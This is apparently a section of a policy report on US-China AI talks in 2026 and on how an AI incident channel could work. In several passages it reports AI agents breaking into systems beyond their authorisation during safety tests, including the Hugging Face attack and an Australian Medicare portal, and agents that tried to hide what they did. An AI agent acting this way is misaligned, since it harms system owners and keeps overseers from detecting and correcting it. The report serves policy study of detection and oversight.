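Deniability makes the influence of unofficial talks hard to trace, because a government can adopt an idea without saying where it found it. Santoro concludes that the question of the nuclear dialogues' real impact is "most certainly unanswerable". For the AI dialogues, the order of events offers some clues.

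The Lima statement is the most likely case of unofficial talks influencing official ones. According to Brookings, Chinese and American experts had agreed months before it that humans should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording is closer to the Lima sentence than to the Western formula of 2022, because it leaves out the earlier steps that inform the decision. Chinese experts with official connections had thus accepted the narrow wording while their government was still declining broader texts, which may have made it easier for Beijing to agree. But the American commission on AI had proposed much the same idea in 2021, and Sullivan's negotiations had begun by late 2023, so the officials could have reached the sentence without the experts' help.

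The Geneva talks of 2024 are evidence that unofficial dialogues had little influence on official ones. Hass calls the official attempt "shambolic" and says the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. By then the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, and Brookings had just published a list of subjects for officials to discuss. If Hass is right, that preparation either did not reach the people who needed it or was not used. By contrast, a Chinese commentary in China-US Focus says unofficial dialogues laid "an important foundation" for talks between the governments.

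The IDAIS scientists had good access to officials in China. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. That enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

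The red lines have so far spread mainly among experts. A World Economic Forum article (2025) proposed similar limits on self-replication, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction, and mentioned the Beijing statement. None of the five red lines appears in the Lima statement or in the first written accounts of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Official interest in AI-directed cyberattacks grew after the capabilities of new models became clear and AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The scientists had warned of such attacks more than two years earlier, but their warning seems to have influenced Washington less than the new capabilities and the break-in did.

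In July 2026, Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a public speech, apparently for the first time. Contributors to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, doubt that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Chinese leaders also have their own advisers, including Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned in July 2025 that systems able to improve themselves might escape control. Foreign scientists may have shaped the Chinese debate behind such advice, but Xi's speech alone does not show that they did.

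Successful unofficial talks can also give a government an excuse to avoid official ones. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 series was working so well. The Americans replied that the series could not replace official talks and that the Chinese argument could endanger it.

AI has so far taken a different course from the nuclear dialogue. According to Concordia AI, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume. Beijing confirmed in May that they would. Scholars may not have persuaded it, since several Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue had also wanted official talks, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". By 2026, though, both governments had their own reasons to meet.

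Official talks could use the experts' work. Hass wants both governments to align their agendas before they meet, and the unofficial teams already know where many of the disagreements lie. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He proposes building on the Lima statement by breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and identifying the risks of using AI at each one.

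## The return of formal AI talks, September to December 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were there for the eighth round of their trade consultations, and AI was one item on a long agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, covers AI only in its last sentence.

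He's presence settled who would lead the Chinese side, which had still been open in early September. The only other official China Daily names is Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. It does not mention Michael Kratsios or Yin Hejun, the science officials Reuters' source had thought might take part, though either side may have brought specialists without announcing them.

Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the German broadcaster DW, adds that the two sides agreed to meet again. It also gives the likely reason for the proposal: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems during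 safety tests. The idea was not new to Beijing, as the two governments had been discussing a hotline since at least May.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators had instead attributed the Trump administration's interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. That fear may have added to the administration's interest, but a proposal to report dangerous incidents is a much more fitting response to the break-ins than to competition for partners.

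### Whether New York was the first dialogue

On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The Chinese text in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* has the same qualification, but the headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) omits it, which leaves the impression that the Geneva meeting of 2024 never happened. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, because China's foreign ministry had led the Geneva delegation, outside the trade mechanism. The wording also suited both governments. Trump's officials can more easily present a first dialogue as their own achievement than the second round of a dialogue that Biden started.

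On 28 September, the commerce ministry said that He and Bessent were to set up the AI Dialogue as the two countries' lead trade negotiators, and that the New York session counted as its first meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and did not mention trade, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Guo was answering a reporter who had asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, and he said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for that.

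The two ministries described the same talks differently, which could matter if relations worsen. If the dialogue belongs to the trade mechanism, it has no obvious organiser once the trade negotiators stop meeting, whereas another ministry could take over a dialogue between governments. For now, the AI talks depend on a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 November and that the two sides have extended by only two months.

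The Treasury now leads the talks for the United States, but that may also change. Shortly before the New York session, Trump said he would appoint a new AI adviser and create an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. Either could take a role in the talks.

### What the two governments put in writing

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. Officials had settled the AI items before the presidents met, since China's commerce ministry lists them among the results of the 20 to 23 September trade consultations.

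In May, only Beijing had announced a dialogue, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time. The September publication was a step forward because both governments confirmed the dialogue in writing, first Washington and then Beijing.

The table compares the American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

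| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

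The two versions are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. They match more closely than the first readouts from Lima did, and the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording line by line. Both discuss benefits alongside risks, as the Chinese delegation had wanted to do at Geneva.

The governments promised only to exchange views, meet again and open a line for reporting incidents. Neither promised to act on any risk it learned of. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the published terms leave unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

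The White House published the agreement on 25 September, five days after Bessent described the notification proposal. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took Sullivan more than a year. The difference is less surprising given that agreeing to talk requires a smaller concession from a government than stating how it controls its arsenal.

### "Super intelligence"

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump objects to the older name because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new one.

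Beijing's answer was polite and noncommittal. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes an unnamed foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". But Xinhua's report of the agreement, Guo's remarks two days later and the Chinese account of Xi's words in November all kept "artificial intelligence". The presidents seem to have agreed that each side may use its own term.

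Trump's term could cause confusion because he uses it for AI in general, while AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field. Under the researchers' definition, "SI incidents" would exclude break-ins by today's coding agents, which nobody claims are that capable. Neither government has shown any sign of intending this, and Bessent made his proposal after break-ins by such agents. But the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua teams have spent years comparing definitions of far less ambiguous words. The delegations could prevent the confusion by stating in one sentence that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing.

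### Military communications, and the limits Trump set

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit included another item relevant to nuclear risk, an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two countries' armed forces and communicating better during them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the one-page Chinese text as light on details. In September, the governments announced only that they intended to sign the memorandum.

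The memorandum could do more than the AI Dialogue to address the concerns behind the Lima statement, even though the memorandum's summary does not mention AI. If a warning system mistook a harmless event for an attack, military commanders would need to talk at once, but finance officials run the AI Dialogue. A communication line between the two militaries would be useful whatever caused the false alarm.

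Trump signaled that he wanted the AI talks to have little effect. The day after the visit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." Xi had been more cautious in Washington, where he said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

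### Bessent's plans for November

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

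This was a wider agenda than the one he had described in May, when he wanted mainly to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. It now included misunderstandings between the two systems, a danger that the governments themselves create. It was also closer to what scientists had been discussing in unofficial meetings, where testing and human oversight are standard subjects. Bessent still warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

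His plan is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up American technology. A laboratory can keep its model private and still explain how it checks whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. But the test results show what the model can do, and a rival may learn from a good testing method how to build a better model. Singer's May proposal dealt with part of this problem by letting each side withhold its most sensitive prompts. Bessent did not say what he would withhold, at least in the passages Reuters reported.

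### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting went ahead even though three days earlier, despite China's objections, the United States had restricted Chinese remote access to advanced chips.

Xi's remark on AI is the only one from the meeting that a published account clearly records. According to Global Times (2026), which relies on Xinhua, he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. The report does not record that Trump accepted this appeal. In the same report, Trump speaks of keeping up the momentum in relations and does not mention AI.

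Xi's phrase "human control" refers to AI as a whole, not specifically to weapons. The party journal's July essay had given it a much wider meaning than who gives an order to fire.

Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the day of the meeting that he had said both leaders wanted regulations. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

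Perhaps Trump rejects rules written by many countries but is willing to make some with Xi. That would match the American votes against the United Nations resolutions of 2025. But he opposes "anything to control" AI, which leaves him little room to agree to guardrails of any kind.

Trump had already mentioned joint guardrails as a possibility after the Beijing summit in May, although KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, calls them a new move for him. Six months later he sounded certain about them, but he still did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. He also had reasons at home to sound concerned about AI. The report mentions a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

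### Bessent's claim about military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip. His wording changes over the course of the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report.

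He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", the broadest version of the rule. He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The difference between these versions is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander approves an operation in which AI-guided drones carry out 200 strikes in an hour. Under the last version, this single approval is enough, and software may choose all 200 targets. Under the first, a person has to take part in every strike. One officer would then have

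3,600 seconds ÷ 200 = 18 seconds

for each decision. With twelve officers sharing the work, each would have 216 seconds per strike, or a little over three and a half minutes. An army that accepted the first version would need more staff or would have to fight more slowly, while an army that accepted the last would hardly notice.

Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether approval of an operation would cover each attack within it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance.

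VOA reported the following week that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz found that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The understanding therefore has less standing than the Lima statement, which both governments published, and China could deny Bessent's version without contradicting anything it has published.

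Perhaps Xi made his general remark about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent then described the exchange in military terms. The presidents may instead have discussed weapons and Beijing preferred to leave that out of its readout, but this seems less likely. The first Chinese readout from Lima also left out military AI, but the ministry added it within hours. After Shenzhen, several days passed without the ministry adding it.

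Bessent's account still deserves some weight, because he is the lead US official on relations with China and was on the trip. But he also had a reason to play up the meeting, since the administration had said in advance that it would not announce an agreement on tariff cuts.

If the presidents did agree to such a rule, it would apply to conventional operations, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But it would require only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than the human control in the Lima sentence.

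Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that a clearer rule is needed. China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, he said, and commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions people must make. He also thinks experts have not yet worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Sun Chenghao's proposal for nuclear command systems would be part of this work.

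### The meeting with Putin

On the same trip, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin, the first time the three had met together. According to KJZZ, the only result was an agreement to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. KJZZ's one-sentence summary does not mention AI, but it is too brief to show whether the leaders discussed AI's use in nuclear command.

The meeting would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence and ask Russia to join it. But Russia's opposition had already complicated the Lima negotiation, and unless Moscow accepted the wording this time, China would have had to side openly with Washington. An agreement only to keep talking about nuclear risks avoids that choice.

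### The round reported for 27 November

In the September texts, the governments promised another meeting of the AI Dialogue in November but did not say where it would take place or who would attend. The Korea Times took the promise to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech of 10 November partly supports this reading, since he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between the presidents counted, the governments kept their promise on 19 November. But the reports from Shenzhen do not describe the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had said he expected.

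The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a separate round would follow on 27 November. According to the article, the two governments had confirmed the date, and their teams had met in person and online, again within the trade mechanism, to arrange the agenda and the list of participants. The article does not name an official who confirmed the date. It also says that the governments had promised a meeting in the fourth quarter, whereas the Chinese commerce ministry had promised one before the end of November. The date was also the day after Thanksgiving, an odd though not impossible choice for American officials.

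As of 4 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of this round taking place, of who attended or of what the delegations agreed.

Both sides had been quick to talk about the first session. Bessent spoke to reporters as he left the New York meeting, and Xinhua published its account the next morning. If He and Bessent had met again on 27 November, a week without a word from either would be unusual. The simplest explanation is a postponement. A quiet meeting of specialists is also possible, since one of Reuters' sources had said in the summer that China wanted technical discussions, not political ones.

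Missing the date by a few weeks would do little harm in itself. The talks that Bessent had promised for the summer also started late. But the Geneva track also began with a meeting that both sides called constructive, and they never held a second one.

### What experts expected

American specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little from November. Melanie Sisson of Brookings foresaw no major breakthrough but thought that even a modest agreement could be built on. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic outcome was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system. He called this conversation "the low-hanging fruit", the phrase that Sullivan had rejected for dealings with Beijing. According to the commerce ministry, Bessent and He had already begun such a conversation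 in New York, so Bresnick's goal was achievable, although nobody has published what the two sides told each other.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the most pessimistic forecast. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's position has reason to refuse limits that would keep it in second place, and Trump's remarks show how reluctant the United States is to share anything. McGuire still considered the dialogue useful as a confidence-building measure that would help each government understand the dangers.

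Chinese experts put more weight on the relationship as a whole. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News after the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This would address a weakness in the AI talks, which have so far depended on two presidents who get on well and two negotiators they trust. But the September texts set up no permanent office, and working-level contacts had produced no visible results on AI by early December.

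After the Shenzhen summit, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's approach to China had survived his party's losses in the midterm elections. He wanted working teams to carry out what the presidents had already agreed. He Weiwen, a colleague of Wang's, was more guarded, saying that the two countries had to manage new disputes, such as the one over chips, and that it was up to the United States to remove the obstacles it had created. Both men were speaking about relations in general, to a Communist Party newspaper, on the day of the summit, which the party wanted to present as a success. Fudan's AI governance centre had written about AI specifically in May, before the two sides had held any sessions, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

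The American and Chinese forecasts differ mainly over what the obstacle is. McGuire blames the rivalry itself, which no negotiator can remove, while He Weiwen blames American policy, which Washington could change. The chip rule of 16 November gives some support to both views, since it angered Beijing but did not stop Xi from calling for closer coordination on AI three days later.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If McGuire is right about the limits of the talks, they will add little on AI to what their officials had settled by 25 September. If both governments' published accounts of the meeting mention the role of humans in military AI, that would be good evidence that he was too pessimistic.

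## How a US-China channel for AI incidents could work

The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but each government's published account gives it only one sentence. On 10 November, Bessent described it as a way for the two countries to warn each other rapidly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have settled these questions.

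A useful warning has to get from the engineers who run a model to an official in the other country who can act on it. That takes several steps, and the two governments have published almost nothing about them.

| Step | What it requires | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A company notices what its model has done | No shared standard |
| Report at home | The company tells its own government | No national duty specific to AI in either country |
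| Threshold | The government decides whether to tell the other side | "Serious" incidents, without a definition |
| Contacts | Each side names officials whose messages the other can authenticate | Undefined |
| Message | The sender states the facts in an agreed format | Undefined |
| Reply | The recipient confirms receipt and answers | Undefined |
| Protection of secrets | Both sides limit what messages reveal and who reads them | Undefined |

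### Detection and reports at home

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Some of the year's breaches came to light only months later, and some only because the companies reported themselves, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

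A government can warn others only about incidents that someone has noticed. Agents that hide their activity make detection harder, so a company needs records that its agents cannot alter. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on his own computers, the victim will probably be the first to know, and the developer may never find out. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, but if someone in a third country misuses a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing may not know any more about it than Washington does.

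For a channel to work, companies would have to tell their governments about the incidents they discover. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, says that neither country has a national reporting system specific to AI. That still seems to be true, although some existing rules come close.

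California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or sharply raise the risk of a catastrophe, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. The reports also go to the state, while the federal government would run the channel.

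Federal policy relies on companies to cooperate. Al-Sayed writes that Washington only encourages them to share their models with the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test the main American laboratories' models before release, but these tests would not reveal what an agent had done during training.

China has stricter rules for cybersecurity in general. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour and most other network operators to report them within four. It is unclear whether a Chinese company would have to report an agent that broke into a system abroad. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 national emergency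 plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This shows that officials are concerned, but a company would still need to know what to report and to whom.

Al-Sayed considers a government channel pointless without regulation of AI companies, and fears it would distract from the companies' responsibility for safety failures. Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, also find reporting in both countries underdeveloped, but they would start on the channel anyway because waiting for mature rules may take too long. The events of 2026 partly support both views. Companies reported incidents voluntarily, so a channel would have had information to pass on. But they reported when it suited them, and delay makes a warning much less useful.

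### Which incidents to report

Experts have proposed different thresholds for telling the other government about an AI incident. Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh would set a higher threshold, under which the incident must endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that threaten national security.

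The Australian case shows how much the choice matters. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that the agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of the country's public health insurance system, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

| Threshold | Proposed by | Would the Medicare case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent | Triolo | Yes |
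| Threat to national security | Bessent | Unclear |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Chan | Probably not |
| Danger requiring an urgent, large-scale response | Elmgren and Koh | No |

A threshold based on harm can be slow to apply, because a company may need weeks to establish what harm an agent has done. It can usually tell much sooner that the agent entered a system without permission. Unauthorised access alone can also cause a misunderstanding, because a government that finds an intruder in its network does not know what the intruder intends.

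The lower threshold would produce more messages. If American and Chinese companies together reported 200 break-ins a year in the other country, and 2% of them did serious harm, a threshold based on access would produce about four messages a week, while one based on harm would produce four a year. A small office could handle four a week, and its staff would get regular practice. Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to keep the channel working through routine exchanges, but their high threshold for incidents would not provide them.

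A few incidents would need a much faster route. Melanie Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to certain non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

### Who would answer

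The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that "the real questions are whether the text defines an 'incident'" and "who sits at each end", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent and He lead the AI Dialogue, but the channel needs people who can read a technical report at any hour.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American side of the channel with technical help from CAISI, since it already runs a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, which has the technical knowledge the ministry lacks. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to break off military contacts when relations worsen.

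Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). He worries that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Civilian staff could do little about that, so both a civilian line and a military line may be necessary, with a rule for passing an incident from one to the other.

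Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department already has formal responsibility for AI. Washington divides the subject among several agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Washington saw the 2024 Geneva talks as a specialised way to manage risk, while Beijing saw them more as part of stabilising the whole relationship. If each government staffed the channel accordingly, an American engineer might end up talking to a Chinese diplomat who specialises in the United States.

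Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes making the channel part of a standing dialogue with working groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Participants would agree on definitions beforehand and review each incident afterwards. Including company representatives would help address the private sector's absence from the official talks, which The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* identifies as a weakness.

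Each side must also be able to tell that a message is genuine. An impostor could report a fictitious accident to distract the other government from a real attack, and AI can now imitate a known official's voice. Fixed lines, codes and callbacks to a number agreed in advance would reduce this risk. None is technically difficult, but the two governments have to exchange the codes and the names of their contacts before an incident occurs.

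### What a message would contain

Under Jiang's proposal, the sender could say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, that it was unauthorised, or that the government is still investigating it. The third option is probably the most useful in the first hours, because it does not commit the sender to an explanation that may turn out to be wrong.

A first message could state when the activity began, which systems it reached, whether it has stopped and whom to call. More details could follow. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, without judging who was to blame. They point to existing models for a common format, such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

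The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reporting an incident from two related activities: routinely sharing information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in companies' models, and responding to an incident in real time with those it affects. The September texts promise a way to communicate about incidents but do not say that either government will help the other stop one. Bessent has said future talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

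Getting a reply may be harder than getting a warning. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days or longer. China has not answered American calls in past crises. One remedy would be for both governments to agree in advance that a duty officer must confirm receipt of a warning within, say, 30 minutes, without waiting for a decision on the response. The officer would not need political approval to do this, and the sender would at least know that someone had read the warning.

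Warnings and replies can both give away secrets. A warning reveals what a company's model can do and how poorly the company was watching it. A reply can reveal whether the recipient had noticed the intruder, and a government may not want a rival to know it hadn't. For this reason too, a bare acknowledgement should be enough at first. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The governments would have to agree, for instance, not to use each other's warnings to look for weak points, but nobody could check whether they kept that promise.

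### If the Medicare files had been Chinese

According to the reported timeline, OpenAI's agent accessed the Medicare files on 18 June 2026, OpenAI learned of this in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. EconoTimes gives only the month of the access, June. On these dates, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the incident and another 10 to 40 to tell the government.

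If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the channel would have carried no warning for at least the first 44 days, because OpenAI did not know what had happened and could not have told Washington. If OpenAI had been required to report within a day of its discovery, and American officials had taken one more day to decide whether to warn Beijing, the warning would have arrived 46 to 76 days after the access, an improvement of 8 to 38 days. Better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened the delay further.

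OpenAI might also have taken longer to tell a Chinese ministry than it took to tell Australia, an American ally, because it would probably have consulted the US government first. American officials would then have had to decide whether the agent's access to non-public files was serious enough to report, even without evidence that it had seen anyone's personal records. Under two of the four thresholds above, they would probably not have reported it.

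A channel might have helped most if the Chinese had noticed the intrusion first. Investigators who traced the intruder to an American company would have had reason to suspect American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway". With a channel, Beijing could have asked Washington, which would have had no answer ready but could have told OpenAI where to look. The company might then have found the incident in June instead of August.

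The channel therefore needs to carry questions as well as warnings. The September sentence on "a bilateral communication channel" allows for this, but Bessent has spoken only of one government notifying the other.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed to report

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph runner, and that the ambassador could only hope the runner would not stop on the way. The two governments used the hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and an American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983.

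The US-Soviet hotline did not require either country to report anything. A separate agreement on nuclear accidents added reporting duties in 1971, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for handling routine notices.

| Arrangement | What each side had to report | Who staffed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing; leaders used it when they chose | Military crews at the Pentagon and a Soviet team in Moscow |
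| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents, alarming signals on warning systems, certain missile launches | No office of its own; urgent messages went by hotline |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Missile launches at first, later many notices under arms control treaties | The State Department in Washington, the defence ministry in Moscow |

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement is the closest model for AI incidents. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war, even if it did not yet know the cause. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Here the country that might be under attack had to notify the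 other, as Beijing would in the case of the Medicare files.

Ruhl, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, proposed an AI version of the 1971 agreement shortly after the Geneva talks. It could include advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, as the original did for planned missile launches. Notice of training runs looks unrealistic in 2026 because Trump has refused to share the American lead, but an agreement limited to accidents would require much less of both countries.

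Elmgren and Koh report that a State Department official directs the American centre, with a serving senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, as deputy. They suggest the same arrangement for AI, with a deputy from CAISI. A diplomat and a technical expert would then already be working together when an incident occurred. According to Al-Sayed, agreeing on a format for short messages like the centres' would also push both governments to settle technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

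But the two governments owned their nuclear weapons and so knew directly what they were reporting, whereas frontier models belong to companies. A false notice about a missile launch also risks quick exposure, because the other side's satellites can detect launches. An AI agent's break-in may leave traces only on the victim's computers and the developer's.

### Warnings that may be false

A government that had ordered a break-in would have good reason to call it an accident. It could blame an experimental agent and promise to investigate, gaining time to finish the operation. China might also mistake an honest warning from Washington for a cover story and retaliate against an attack that never took place. The Straits Times lists mistrust among the main reasons to doubt that the two governments would use the alert system effectively.

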